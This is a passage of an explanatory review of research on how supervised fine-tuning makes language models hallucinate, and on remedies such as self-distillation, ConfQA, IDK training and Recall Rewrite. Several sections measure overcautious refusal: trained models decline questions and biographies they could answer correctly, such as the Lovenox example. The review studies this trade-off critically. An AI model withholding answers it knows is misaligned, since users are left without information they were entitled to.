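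Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, offer a possible link. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on facts about invented people and found that unknown facts reduced the model's attention to the person's name in a question. The harm spread mainly to tasks with similar wording, where accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points, compared with 6 to 7 points on tasks with different wording. Whether the tasks had the same meaning made little difference.

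Some of the apparent forgetting may also be a failure to recall. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8% after fine-tuning on medical questions. But fine-tuning barely changed its accuracy when the same trivia questions came with answer options. The model evidently still had much of the knowledge, so a different training method might keep it accessible.

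### Self-distillation

The main remedy in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* is self-distillation, a three-step method that penalises a model for drifting from an earlier version of itself.

1. Train the model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learns the question-and-answer format.
2. Save a frozen copy of the model at that point, to serve as the teacher.
3. Continue training on known and unknown facts together, with an added penalty when the model's probabilities for the next token differ from the teacher's.

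The loss in the third step is

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_distill = τ² · average over tokens of KL( softmax(z_T / τ) ‖ softmax(z_S / τ) )

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss. z_T and z_S are the scores that the teacher and the model being trained give to every possible next token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The researchers set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5, which squares each probability before rescaling, so the most likely tokens count for more.

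The two terms conflict on a new fact because the first rewards the new answer and the second penalizes the change. Raising λ to 1.5 protected more old facts but made the model learn new ones more slowly, and lowering it had the opposite effect.

The timing of the snapshot matters too. A snapshot taken before any fine-tuning worked poorly as a teacher, perhaps because it made it harder for the model to learn the format. Among snapshots taken after the first pass, later ones gave less protection.

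The table compares the remedies on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the best setting tested for LoRA.

| Training method | Known facts outside training, right at the end (%) | New facts learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, known facts only | 95.8 | none given |
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Penalty on distance from the snapshot's weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| LoRA | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |
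| Updating attention only | 93.1 | 1.0 |

With self-distillation, the model ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 for ordinary SFT, and it learned almost as many new facts. Self-distillation takes some extra computation to run the teacher. LoRA prevented only about a third of the damage.

The protection seems to depend on matching the teacher's most likely tokens. In a separate test with 10,000 spliced names, matching only the top 76 at each position cut the loss from about 10 points to 3, while matching 76 random tokens did not help.

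### Freezing parameters

A developer who doesn't want the model to learn new facts can freeze some of its weights. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Earlier research links stored facts to the feed-forward part, though attention is also involved.

When the researchers updated only the attention weights, the model learned the format but almost none of the unknown facts, and it kept nearly all the facts it already knew. Its score on the known training questions was slightly lower, at 94.6% against 99.0%. Updating only the feed-forward weights did as much harm as ordinary SFT. Across all the combinations they tried, the harm rose with the number of new facts the model learned.

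In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, updating all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to restrict training to one of the component matrices. Anyone using this method would have to find out which weights to freeze in their own model.

### The remedies on ordinary instruction data

The researchers also trained the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. They tested its accuracy on 229 highly known facts. They measured its general quality with AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares the small model's answers to 200 instructions with reference answers.

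| Training method | Known facts right at the end (%) | AlpacaEval preference rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.0 | 38.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 79.5 | 50.5 |
| Self-distillation | 85.2 | 52.3 |
| Updating attention only | 86.0 | 47.2 |

The researchers report that ordinary SFT lost 7.4 points, measured from 86.9%, the highest score in any of the runs. Measured from the starting model, the loss was 2.6 points. The final gap between ordinary SFT and self-distillation is 5.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to +13 when calculated from the totals alone. A benefit from self-distillation on realistic data is therefore plausible but uncertain. Comparing the two methods question by question might settle whether the benefit is real.

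The study provides even less evidence about other abilities. Its only general test is AlpacaEval, and with 200 instructions, comparing total scores can reliably detect only losses of about 14 points or more. The study could therefore easily have missed a moderate decline in mathematics or programming.

### Learning from a larger model's probabilities

Self-distillation takes its target probabilities from an earlier version of the same model. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2025) took them from a larger model and measured a different kind of hallucination, in which a summary makes claims that the source article does not support.

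Nguyen and colleagues think SFT makes models overconfident because it treats each token of the training answer as the only correct one. If the training sentence is "The student did well in physics", for example, the loss treats "maths" as a wrong way to end it. They added a second term to the loss, with an adjustable weight α, that rewards the model for matching the teacher's probabilities, in which both subjects can be likely.

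They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions, using teachers of 13, 70 and 32 billion parameters. The models then summarized BBC news articles from the XSUM dataset, and an automatic test checked whether each article supported its summary. These are the scores at the largest α tried for each model.

| Model in training | Ordinary SFT | With teacher's probabilities |
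|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 73.8 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0 | 77.6 |

On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, gains ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points. A second hallucination detector, based on the model's attention, showed a decline in three of the six comparisons. Scores on four general benchmarks changed by −1.1 to +3.1 points relative to ordinary SFT, but these were multiple-choice tests, which can miss problems in written replies.

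The gains are small, and they may have come from better guidance rather than the softer targets, because the teachers were larger models than the students. A student can also learn its teacher's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure false claims about the world, so their result only indirectly supports using the method to reduce them.

### Why content can matter more than number

For someone assembling a few thousand examples, the content of the answers can matter more than the number of examples. Gekhman and colleagues' single-group training sets were all the same size, but accuracy after 50 passes ranged from 25.8% to 43.2% depending on the set. Training on 10,000 spliced place names did more harm than training on a million random identifiers.

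Dang and colleagues found that removing known facts from the training data can make a model hallucinate more. Their data covered four attributes of each person, such as university and year of birth. They replaced part of the data on one attribute with unknown facts, and either kept or removed the remaining known facts about that attribute. Both training sets contained the same number of unknown facts, but the model hallucinated more when trained on the smaller one. The effect was already severe when the unknown facts amounted to 5% of the attribute's original data.

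Known facts can also repair some of the damage. Dang and colleagues placed a batch of known facts at the end of a training set that otherwise contained only unknown ones. Even when the known facts made up only 5% of the data, placing them last worked much better than mixing them in at random. At 20%, the model answered questions about the invented people almost as accurately as a model trained only on known facts.

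Before training on a small set of short questions, a developer can check whether the model already knows the answers. For 3,000 questions, Gekhman and colleagues' sorting method requires the model to generate 510,000 short answers. Longer training answers are harder to check because each can contain many claims, some known to the model and some not. Becker and colleagues sort these answers claim by claim, and they reproduced the increase in hallucination by changing only the share of known claims in otherwise identical data.

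## ConfQA: 3,000 simple factual questions and a 70-billion-parameter model

A developer who doesn't want to train a model on unfamiliar facts can train it to admit uncertainty instead. *ConfQA* describes how researchers at Meta did this with Llama-3.1-70B, which had already been through large-scale post-training. They trained it on 3,000 questions and reduced its error rate to about 5% or less on four sets of factual questions. Most of that reduction depends on an instruction in the prompt, which the researchers left out when they tested the model's general abilities.

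### Building the training set

The researchers first tested whether the model could judge what it knew. Its stated confidence was far too high. On questions from CRAG, a benchmark for systems that search before answering, a stated confidence of 80% corresponded to an accuracy of 33%. Asking each question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared gave a much better estimate, but this is too slow for everyday use. The training was meant to produce similar caution in a single reply.

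The recipe has five steps.

1. Generate questions from DBpedia, a public database of facts taken from Wikipedia. Each question asks for one attribute of one thing, such as the country where a company is located. Popular, moderately popular and obscure subjects supply 1,000 questions each.
2. Put each question to Llama-3.1-70B, with an instruction to answer only if confident and otherwise say it is unsure.
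3. Have a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, compare the reply with the true answer.
4. If the reply was right, use the true answer as the training label. Otherwise, use "I am unsure about the answer".
5. Train the model on these examples for one pass, with the same cautious instruction in the prompt.

The researchers chose simple attributes because more complicated claims consist of such facts. They hoped that caution about simple facts would carry over to those claims.

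The number 3,000 comes from a longer training run on 27,000 DBpedia questions, with 32 examples per step. The model did best after about 100 steps, or 3,200 examples, and more training could cause overfitting. This suggests that more questions of the same kind would not have helped at these settings. It doesn't show whether three passes through 1,000 questions would have worked as well, or a more varied set of 10,000 would have worked better.

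### Fewer errors, mostly from fewer answers

The test sets were 600 new DBpedia questions, 600 questions from the film database IMDb, all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, and 642 questions from CRAG, some of which require reasoning. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order.

| Questions | Original model | Original, cautious prompt | Trained model | Trained, cautious prompt |
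|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 52.0 / 22.0 / 26.0 | 47.0 / 26.8 / 26.2 | 49.0 / 33.5 / 17.5 | 31.5 / 63.3 / 5.2 |
| IMDb | 44.8 / 34.2 / 21.0 | 40.7 / 36.2 / 23.2 | 43.0 / 42.0 / 16.0 | 32.5 / 63.3 / 4.2 |
| SimpleQA | 20.0 / 44.1 / 35.9 | 16.8 / 48.0 / 35.2 | 17.3 / 55.8 / 26.8 | 4.9 / 93.1 / 2.1 |
| CRAG | 58.7 / 15.6 / 25.7 | 57.5 / 22.3 / 20.2 | 57.0 / 19.6 / 23.4 | 39.4 / 56.2 / 4.4 |

The prompt alone appreciably reduced the original model's errors only on CRAG. Training alone, with no prompt at test time, reduced errors by 2 to 9 percentage points, and training combined with the prompt reduced them by 17 to 34. So the training mainly taught the model to follow the prompt.

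The share of correct answers fell on every set, so the model made fewer errors because it answered fewer questions. The next table shows how many correct answers it lost for each error removed, compared with the original model without the prompt. The column for random withholding shows what this ratio would have been if the original model had dropped answers at random.

| Questions | Training only | Training and prompt | Random withholding | Precision before (%) | Precision after, with prompt (%) |
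|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.35 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 66.7 | 85.9 |
| IMDb | 0.36 | 0.73 | 2.1 | 68.1 | 88.6 |
| SimpleQA | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 35.8 | 70.2 |
| CRAG | 0.74 | 0.91 | 2.3 | 69.6 | 90.0 |

With the prompt, the trained model lost the fewest correct answers per error avoided on SimpleQA (0.45), mostly because the original model had few correct answers to lose. Even withholding answers at random would have lost only 0.56 per error avoided. On DBpedia the trained model lost almost one correct answer per error avoided, but this was still much better than random withholding. Precision rose by about 19 to 34 points across the four sets, which is good evidence that the model learned something about which answers to keep.

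Whether the prompt is worth using depends on the questions. On DBpedia, adding it to the trained model removed 1.4 correct answers for each further error it removed, and the number of correct answers minus incorrect ones fell from 31.5 to 26.3 per 100 questions. On SimpleQA, the same score rose from −9.5 to 2.8, which is only slightly above the 0 that a model would score by always abstaining.

We can't tell from these totals what happened to each question. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, trained Llama 2 assistants to abstain using 8,000 trivia questions. Their over-conservativeness score would help here, since it measures the share of questions the old model answered correctly on which the new one abstains. For ConfQA with the prompt, the totals imply that the model no longer gave at least 39% of its original correct answers on DBpedia and about three quarters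 on SimpleQA. Some of those could have become errors rather than abstentions. Meta's researchers also didn't report a test in which the trained model had to answer every question, which would have shown whether its knowledge was intact.

The reductions with the prompt are too large to be due to chance. Without the prompt, the evidence for a reduction is weaker on IMDb (p = 0.05) and CRAG (p = 0.14).

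### The claim of no regression

Meta's researchers say that the trained model maintains its performance on general benchmarks. Its score rose from 82.7% to 82.8% on MMLU and fell from 66.3% to 65.4% on MMLU-Pro. Using only these overall scores, the 95% confidence intervals for the changes are −0.8 to +1.0 points on MMLU and −2.1 to +0.3 on MMLU-Pro. If training changed whether the model answered correctly on 10% of the MMLU-Pro questions, comparing the two versions question by question would narrow the second interval to −1.5 to −0.3, indicating a small but real loss. Either way, a large loss on these two tests is unlikely.

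But the researchers ran these benchmark tests without the cautious prompt, and without it SimpleQA errors fell only from 35.9% to 26.8%. The error rates of 2% to 5% therefore come from a different prompt than the nearly unchanged benchmark scores. The results support the claim that training on 3,000 examples did little damage to the model's academic knowledge and reasoning, but only when the model is run without the cautious prompt.

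MMLU and MMLU-Pro were also the only general tests, so a decline in programming, for example, could have gone unnoticed. The trained model may also refuse too often, even without the cautious prompt. When tested on longer answers, it declined to write biographies for 12.6% of 183 people, whereas the original model wrote them all.

The biographies the trained model did write may have been better. On VeriScore, precision rose from 35.4% to 42.0% and recall from 40.3% to 46.5%. Even if every biography it declined would have had zero precision before training, dropping those would have raised average precision only to about 40.5%, so abstention alone doesn't seem to explain the whole gain. But *ConfQA* mentions retrieving ten passages for the long-answer tests without making clear which models saw them, so retrieval could explain part of the gain. On two other sets of long answers, precision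 rose by 2.5 points on one and fell by 0.1 on the other.

Given this trade-off, the researchers recommend the prompt for eliminating hallucinations, and ordinary prompting for keeping correct answers while reducing errors as far as possible. This is reasonable for a product that answers only factual questions. A general assistant would need a way to decide when to apply the prompt, and a developer would have to test the whole arrangement, including what happens when a factual question comes up in the middle of another task.

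### Using abstention to trigger a search

Abstaining also does less harm if the system can look the answer up. Meta's researchers built a system that starts the model and a web search at the same time. If the model abstains, or the question is about something that changes over time, the system waits for the search and uses its result. Otherwise, it stops the search early and uses the model's answer.

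| System | SimpleQA right / wrong (%) | SimpleQA median time (s) | CRAG right / wrong (%) | CRAG median time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no search | 20.0 / 35.9 | 0.5 | 58.7 / 25.7 | 0.5 |
| Search for every question | 78.1 / 10.5 | 1.9 | 61.1 / 23.8 | 1.9 |
| Search when the trained model is unsure | 77.2 / 11.5 | 1.8 | 62.3 / 23.5 | 1.3 |

Letting the trained model decide when to answer was about as accurate as searching every time, and a third faster on CRAG. It saved very little time on SimpleQA, because the model passed 93% of the questions to the search.

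But the search brought back many of the errors. On CRAG, the full system was wrong 23.5% of the time, hardly less than the original model with no search or extra training. The researchers say accuracy could exceed 95% if the search correctly answered every question the model passed on. Measured accuracy on CRAG was 62.3%, which they attribute to their simple search system and the number of questions that require reasoning over the results.

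### Which parts of the recipe matter

The researchers also changed one part of the recipe at a time. All results below are percentages, measured with the cautious prompt at test time.

| Training recipe | DBpedia right | DBpedia wrong | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47.0 | 26.2 | 16.8 | 35.2 |
| ConfQA | 31.5 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| True answers as labels throughout | 48.0 | 49.2 | 17.8 | 68.4 |
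| No cautious prompt in training | 36.0 | 13.8 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Questions from MMLU | 8.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 general examples added | 20.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Model's own wording for correct answers | 28.5 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

Training on the true answer to every question, including those the model had got wrong, almost doubled the errors on both sets. The researchers connect this to Gekhman and colleagues' finding that training on new facts can cause hallucination. But in Gekhman's experiment the extra errors replaced correct answers. Here the share of correct answers rose by a point, and the extra errors came from questions on which the model would previously have abstained. After training on a few thousand examples, its abstentions on SimpleQA fell from 48.0% to 13.7%.

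The source of the questions also matters. When the researchers used 3,000 MMLU questions instead, the model abstained on 90% of the DBpedia questions and 99% of the SimpleQA questions. They suspect that the variety of tasks in MMLU lowered the model's overall confidence.

Leaving the cautious prompt out of training made the prompt less effective later, and the model made more than twice as many errors on both sets. It made little difference whether the labels for correct answers used the true answer or the model's own wording. With 600 questions, the three-point gap on DBpedia could be due to chance.

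Training on 10,000 general examples made the model abstain more often when the prompt was on, which is harder to explain. Meta's researchers attribute this to feeding the model facts, but 6,000 of those examples came from a set designed to teach models to follow instructions. Without the prompt, the same model got 50.0% of DBpedia questions right and 23.2% wrong, close to the original model's results. The general examples may have made the model follow the cautious instruction more strictly without otherwise changing its behavior.

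### Smaller models

The researchers repeated the training on two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. Each cell again gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. Only the "after" columns show results with the cautious prompt.

| Model | DBpedia before | DBpedia after | SimpleQA before | SimpleQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.3 / 25.8 / 52.8 | 8.3 / 88.7 / 3.0 | 3.8 / 21.6 / 74.5 | 0.8 / 86.1 / 13.1 |
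| Gemma-3-4B | 19.5 / 4.5 / 76.0 | 6.0 / 92.2 / 1.8 | 4.0 / 1.8 / 94.2 | 0.2 / 97.2 / 2.5 |

On DBpedia, both models learned to pick out their better answers, and precision rose from 20–30% to about 75%. On SimpleQA, they learned little more than to decline to answer. The share of their remaining answers that were right rose only from 5% to about 6% for Qwen and from 4% to about 7% for Gemma. The difference from Llama may not be due to size alone, because the researchers used a learning rate 200 times higher for the small models. They tested these models only on the four sets of factual questions, so the results don't show whether the models' other abilities suffered.

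### R-Tuning and IDK training

Two earlier methods also sort questions by whether the model can answer them, but they use different labels. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the true answer in every training example. It then adds a question about whether the model is sure, followed by "I am sure" if the model originally answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it did not. The model therefore always gives an answer, and the developer can discard the ones it marks as unsure.

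Zhang and colleagues tested the method on base models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. They ranked each model's answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which is high when the correct answers come near the top of the list. R-Tuning beat ordinary SFT in 10 of 12 comparisons. On MMLU subjects absent from training, the largest model's average precision was 77.4% with R-Tuning and 67.4% with ordinary SFT. R-Tuned models also declined 87% to 99% of questions that have no answer, such as questions about invented concepts, while models trained with ordinary SFT declined at most 35%. Those test sets contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

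R-Tuning also trains the model on unfamiliar facts, because it keeps the true answers to questions the model got wrong. Meta's researchers suspect this is why it did worse than ConfQA in their comparison. After training on the DBpedia questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 3.7% of SimpleQA right and 13.0% wrong with R-Tuning, compared with 4.9% and 2.1% with ConfQA. Their main results also list an error rate of 41.7% for R-Tuning with MMLU questions, but that figure matches the run without the cautious prompt. An appendix gives 9.1% with that prompt.

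Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, set a stricter standard for what counts as knowledge. They asked Llama-2-7B-chat each question from the trivia collection TriviaQA ten times, and counted the answer as known only if all ten replies were correct. They labeled every other question with a fixed statement that the model didn't know the answer, so this method is often called IDK ("I don't know") training. Their training set, drawn from a pool of 87,622 questions, was larger than ConfQA's 3,000.

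By that standard, the model knew the answers to 45.1% of the test questions. After SFT, it answered 28.6% correctly and only 6.0% incorrectly, but it also declined to answer 19.2% that it knew. Without SFT, the model answered 37.4% correctly when told to admit ignorance.

Cheng and colleagues recovered much of the loss with DPO. They used half the data for SFT and the other half to make pairs of replies. The preferred reply was the correct answer over "I don't know" for a known question, and "I don't know" over an incorrect answer for an unknown one. The share of correct answers rose to 39.3%. On real search queries from another dataset, however, the DPO model either answered correctly or rightly abstained on 66.5% of questions, compared with 69.9% for the SFT model. Meta's researchers tried only SFT and left DPO for later work, so it's unknown whether DPO would recover some of the correct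 answers that ConfQA loses.

For comparison, Meta's researchers adapted IDK training to their 3,000 DBpedia questions and required four correct replies out of five. With the cautious prompt, the model answered at most 1.5% of the questions in each set incorrectly, the lowest error rate of any method in the main comparison, but it got only 17.0% of DBpedia and 0.6% of SimpleQA right. The results differ without the prompt. The table gives correct minus incorrect answers per 100 questions.

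| Training, tested without the prompt | DBpedia | IMDb | SimpleQA | CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfQA | 31.5 | 27.0 | −9.5 | 33.6 |
| IDK | 29.3 | 27.2 | −6.2 | 35.2 |

IDK training was slightly ahead on three of the four sets. ConfQA's advantage over it therefore depends on the cautious prompt, and might shrink if the standard for a known answer were less strict. R-Tuning similarly lets a developer choose how confident the model must be before its answer counts. A fair ranking of the three methods would compare them at the same rate of abstention.

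Cheng and colleagues also found that the labels have to be based on the answers of the model being trained. When they used labels based on two other models' answers, the share of correct answers fell from 28.6% to 18.4% with one and 8.9% with the other. The other models' datasets contained more "I don't know" labels, which probably explains part of the drop.

### Calibration from about 1,000 graded answers

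Independent evidence indicates that a model can learn to judge its answers from even fewer examples than ConfQA used. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) had models of 7 to 13 billion parameters answer questions from 16 datasets and marked each answer right or wrong. They used LoRA to train each model to predict the mark from the question and answer. For the main test, they removed the answer choices from MMLU so the models had to write their own answers.

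About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat simpler methods, such as asking the model for a percentage or comparing ten sampled answers. More data kept improving performance, but the gains shrank after about 5,000 examples, and 1,000 were almost as useful as 20,000. Penalising the model for drifting from its original predictions also helped. Averaged over six models, this reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 29.9 to 10.8 percentage points.

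Kapoor and colleagues then tested what the models had learned. They replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original marks, so that only the question could help predict the mark. A model trained this way did surprisingly well, though clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. The models seem to have learned partly to assess an answer and partly to recognise the kinds of question they tend to get wrong.

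The same may be true of ConfQA, which suppressed answers most for obscure subjects. Models usually make more errors on those, so the pattern could reflect good judgement about which answers are likely to be wrong. It could also reflect a cruder rule of not answering when a name is unfamiliar. Comparing questions the model could and couldn't answer correctly before training, all about equally obscure subjects, could separate the two explanations.

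Kapoor and colleagues avoid the question of regression by using separate models for answering and for judging. The original weights produce the answer, and the LoRA weights are used only to estimate whether it is right. A developer could withhold answers below a chosen confidence without changing how the model writes them, though each answer would require extra computation. Kapoor and colleagues would prefer a single model that does both, but they expect it would be hard to train without harming its other abilities, partly because its answers, and therefore the correct judgments of them, would keep changing during training.

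## Recall Rewrite: 3,468 answers cut down to what the model already knows

ConfQA sorts whole questions by whether the model can answer them. Recall Rewrite, which Becker and colleagues published in August 2026, cuts only the claims unfamiliar to the model from longer training answers. A model trained on the edited answers makes far fewer false claims, partly because it refuses to write half of the biographies in the test.

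### How the method works

For training data, Becker and colleagues took the opening message and its human-written answer from 3,468 conversations in Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, and used a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, to edit the answers.

1. GPT-5-mini splits each answer into separate claims and marks those that require knowledge. These include things the answer only implies, such as the three-line form of a haiku.
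2. For each of these claims, it writes five questions that ask for the fact without giving it away.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5-mini judges whether each of the ten answers entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. A fixed rule classifies the claim as known or unknown.
6. GPT-5-mini removes the unknown claims with the smallest possible edits. If too little remains, it replaces the whole answer with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."
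7. Becker and colleagues train the base model on the edited answers for five passes.

For question j, let eⱼ be the number of answers that entail the claim and dⱼ the number that contradict it. The claim counts as known if

(number of questions with eⱼ ≥ 1) ≥ 2 and (number of questions with dⱼ ≥ 1) ≤ 2

So the model must state the claim in its answers to at least two of the five questions, and may contradict it in at most two. One answer isn't enough because the question's wording might give the claim away. Some contradictions are allowed because a vague question can have several valid answers.

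One prompt asks what dark matter is, and the human answer says it makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of the base model's answers gave 27%. None of the five questions produced an answer that entailed the claim, and all five produced answers that contradicted it, so the claim failed both parts of the rule. GPT-5-mini deleted that sentence and left the rest of the answer unchanged. The deleted claim is true. The model's figure of 27% is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, not of matter alone.

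Most answers changed little. About 79% of the claims that require knowledge passed, and excluding refusals, the median edited answer kept 97% of its characters. GPT-5-mini turned 302 answers into refusals. The editing cost about $44.

These examples are the model's entire SFT data, rather than extra training for a finished assistant. The comparison model, trained on the original answers, does not have much ability to lose, since it scores 57.5% on IFEval, compared with 86.0% for Alibaba's own assistant.

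### Known facts that fail the test

The filter also removes some claims that the model knows. One answer said that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers, but it named a wrong city for three of the questions, so the claim failed. About 19% of the removed claims had no contradicting answer. They failed because GPT-5-mini judged that too few of the model's answers entailed them.

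Questions can also fail to draw out facts that a model has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95% to 98% of the facts when given the text that led up to them. But without extended reasoning, they could not consistently recall 25% to 33% of the facts across differently worded questions. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

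The dark matter claim may be a similar case. One of the base model's answers also put ordinary matter at 5%, which would make dark matter about 84% of all matter (27 / (27 + 5)). Consistent recall may still be the better standard for editing training answers, because a model writing a paragraph usually has to produce each fact directly.

### Three other ways to edit the answers

Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with three other methods on the same prompts. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) replaced human answers to factual prompts with the base model's own answers, which should contain less information that is new to the model. In a pilot experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had a FActScore of 37.9% after training on its own biographies and 35.7% after training on biographies written with access to a search system, even though the search-assisted biographies were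 more accurate.

With Llama-2-70B and 3,200 Open Assistant examples, FLAME raised the FActScore for biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. The average biography had about seven fewer false claims and one fewer true claim. Lin and colleagues then added a DPO stage that rewarded both factual accuracy and following instructions. Compared with ordinary SFT and DPO, the full method reduced false claims from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography and raised true ones from 24.6 to 25.9, so the improvement did not come from writing less. However, the DPO stage used another 20,000 prompts, so the full method uses more than a few thousand training examples.

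Becker and colleagues repeated only FLAME's SFT stage and found no benefit. A 4-billion-parameter model's own answers probably contain more errors than a 70-billion-parameter model's, and the SFT stage does not check them. In Evidence Rewrite, another method Becker and colleagues propose, the base model writes an answer and expands it, then GPT-4o-mini checks the claims against Wikipedia and writes a new answer from the supported ones.

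Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, start from the human answers, as Recall Rewrite does, but estimate familiarity from the model's probabilities. Their method, UNIT-cut, looks at the likely alternatives to each token x in a claim and calculates

c(x) = P(alternatives with the same meaning) / P(alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning)

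uncertainty of the claim = 1 − product of c(x) over its tokens

If a model splits its probability equally between the right year and a wrong one, c is 0.5 at that point. UNIT-cut removes the most uncertain quarter of all claims. The method needs no probing questions, but it removes the same share no matter how much the model knows.

In Wu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, UNIT-cut raised the share of true claims in biographies by 3 to 21 percentage points, depending on the training data. A GPT-4o judge, told to ignore whether claims were true, rated the answers less informative. Wu and colleagues also trained models to keep uncertain claims but list them at the end. These lists separated false claims from true ones with a balanced accuracy of 50% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Token probabilities are evidently a weak guide to whether an individual claim is true, though they may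 still help in choosing training data.

### Fewer false claims, and fewer true ones

Becker and colleagues asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people. The false-claim counts below are estimates calculated from the other columns. The supported share excludes refusals.

| Training answers | FActScore (%) | Refusals | True claims | False claims | Claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
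| Original | 34.1 | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0 |
| FLAME | 33.4 | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 39.9 | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3 |
| UNIT-cut | 43.1 | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 76.4 | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2 |

Recall Rewrite raised the FActScore by 42 points, but this version of the score counts every refusal as fully accurate. Excluding refusals, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, about half as large a gain.

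Even that comparison overstates how much the writing improved, because the model refused to write about the harder people. On the 248 biographies that both models wrote, 48.5% of claims were true for the model trained on the original answers (an average of 14.7 true and 15.6 false) and 56.3% for Recall Rewrite (10.3 true and 8.0 false). About 12 of the 20 points therefore came from refusing the harder biographies, and about 8 from changes in the ones the model still wrote. Shorter biographies may account for some of those 8 points, since the average fell from about 30 claims to 18, and Min and colleagues found that later claims tend to be less accurate.

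The refusals were well chosen. The model declined to write about 252 people, and for 224 of them, the other model got fewer than 40% of its claims right. For instance, the other model described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. Overall, Recall Rewrite lost about 0.36 true claims for each false one it removed, while cutting claims at random would have lost 0.56.

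The trade is less favourable on subjects the model knows better. WildHalu asks about 500 subjects in fields such as computing, finance and culture.

| Training answers | FActScore (%) | Refusals | True claims | False claims | Claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.4 | 2 | 8,059 | 2,500 | 76.6 |
| FLAME | 74.4 | 6 | 7,882 | 2,900 | 73.0 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 78.3 | 1 | 7,842 | 1,900 | 80.1 |
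| UNIT-cut | 79.4 | 0 | 8,111 | 1,900 | 81.2 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.1 | 55 | 6,157 | 1,200 | 84.2 |

Here Recall Rewrite lost about 1.5 true claims for each false one it removed. It refused to describe Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, although the other model made 21 claims about the drug and all were correct.

UNIT-cut has the lower FActScore, but the evidence that it improved answers is stronger. It removed about a third of the false claims in the biographies and a quarter of those on WildHalu, while the number of true claims hardly changed. In these results, it is the better of the two methods for someone who wants to keep as much correct content as possible.

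### Refusal examples and familiar claims

Recall Rewrite's advantage over UNIT-cut on biographies depends heavily on its 302 refusal examples. When Becker and colleagues reduced these to 100, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252. It did worse than UNIT-cut on both accuracy and the number of true claims, with 43.9% of its claims supported and 2,989 true ones. On WildHalu it was still slightly more accurate than UNIT-cut, at 82.8%.

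But refusal examples alone do not make a model cautious. In another experiment, Becker and colleagues built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. Among the claims that require knowledge, they varied the share that the model already knew.

| Known claims in training (%) | Biographies refused | True claims in biographies | Supported, biographies (%) | Supported, WildHalu (%) |
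|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 | 84.7 |
| 50 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 | 78.7 |
| 0 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 | 79.0 |

Two training sets with the same number of refusal examples led to 214 and 13 refusals. Such examples probably teach the model to refuse only if the other answers in the set stay within its knowledge, because answers full of unfamiliar claims train it to answer whether or not it knows.

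This is the study's best evidence that the familiarity of the training claims matters, and it agrees with what Gekhman and colleagues found for short answers. But accuracy hardly changed between 50% and 0%, so the effect is not proportional. Answers averaged 16.5 claims in the fully known set and 12.6 in the fully unknown set, so length may explain some of the difference. Becker and colleagues ran this experiment on only one base model.

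### Right and wrong refusals

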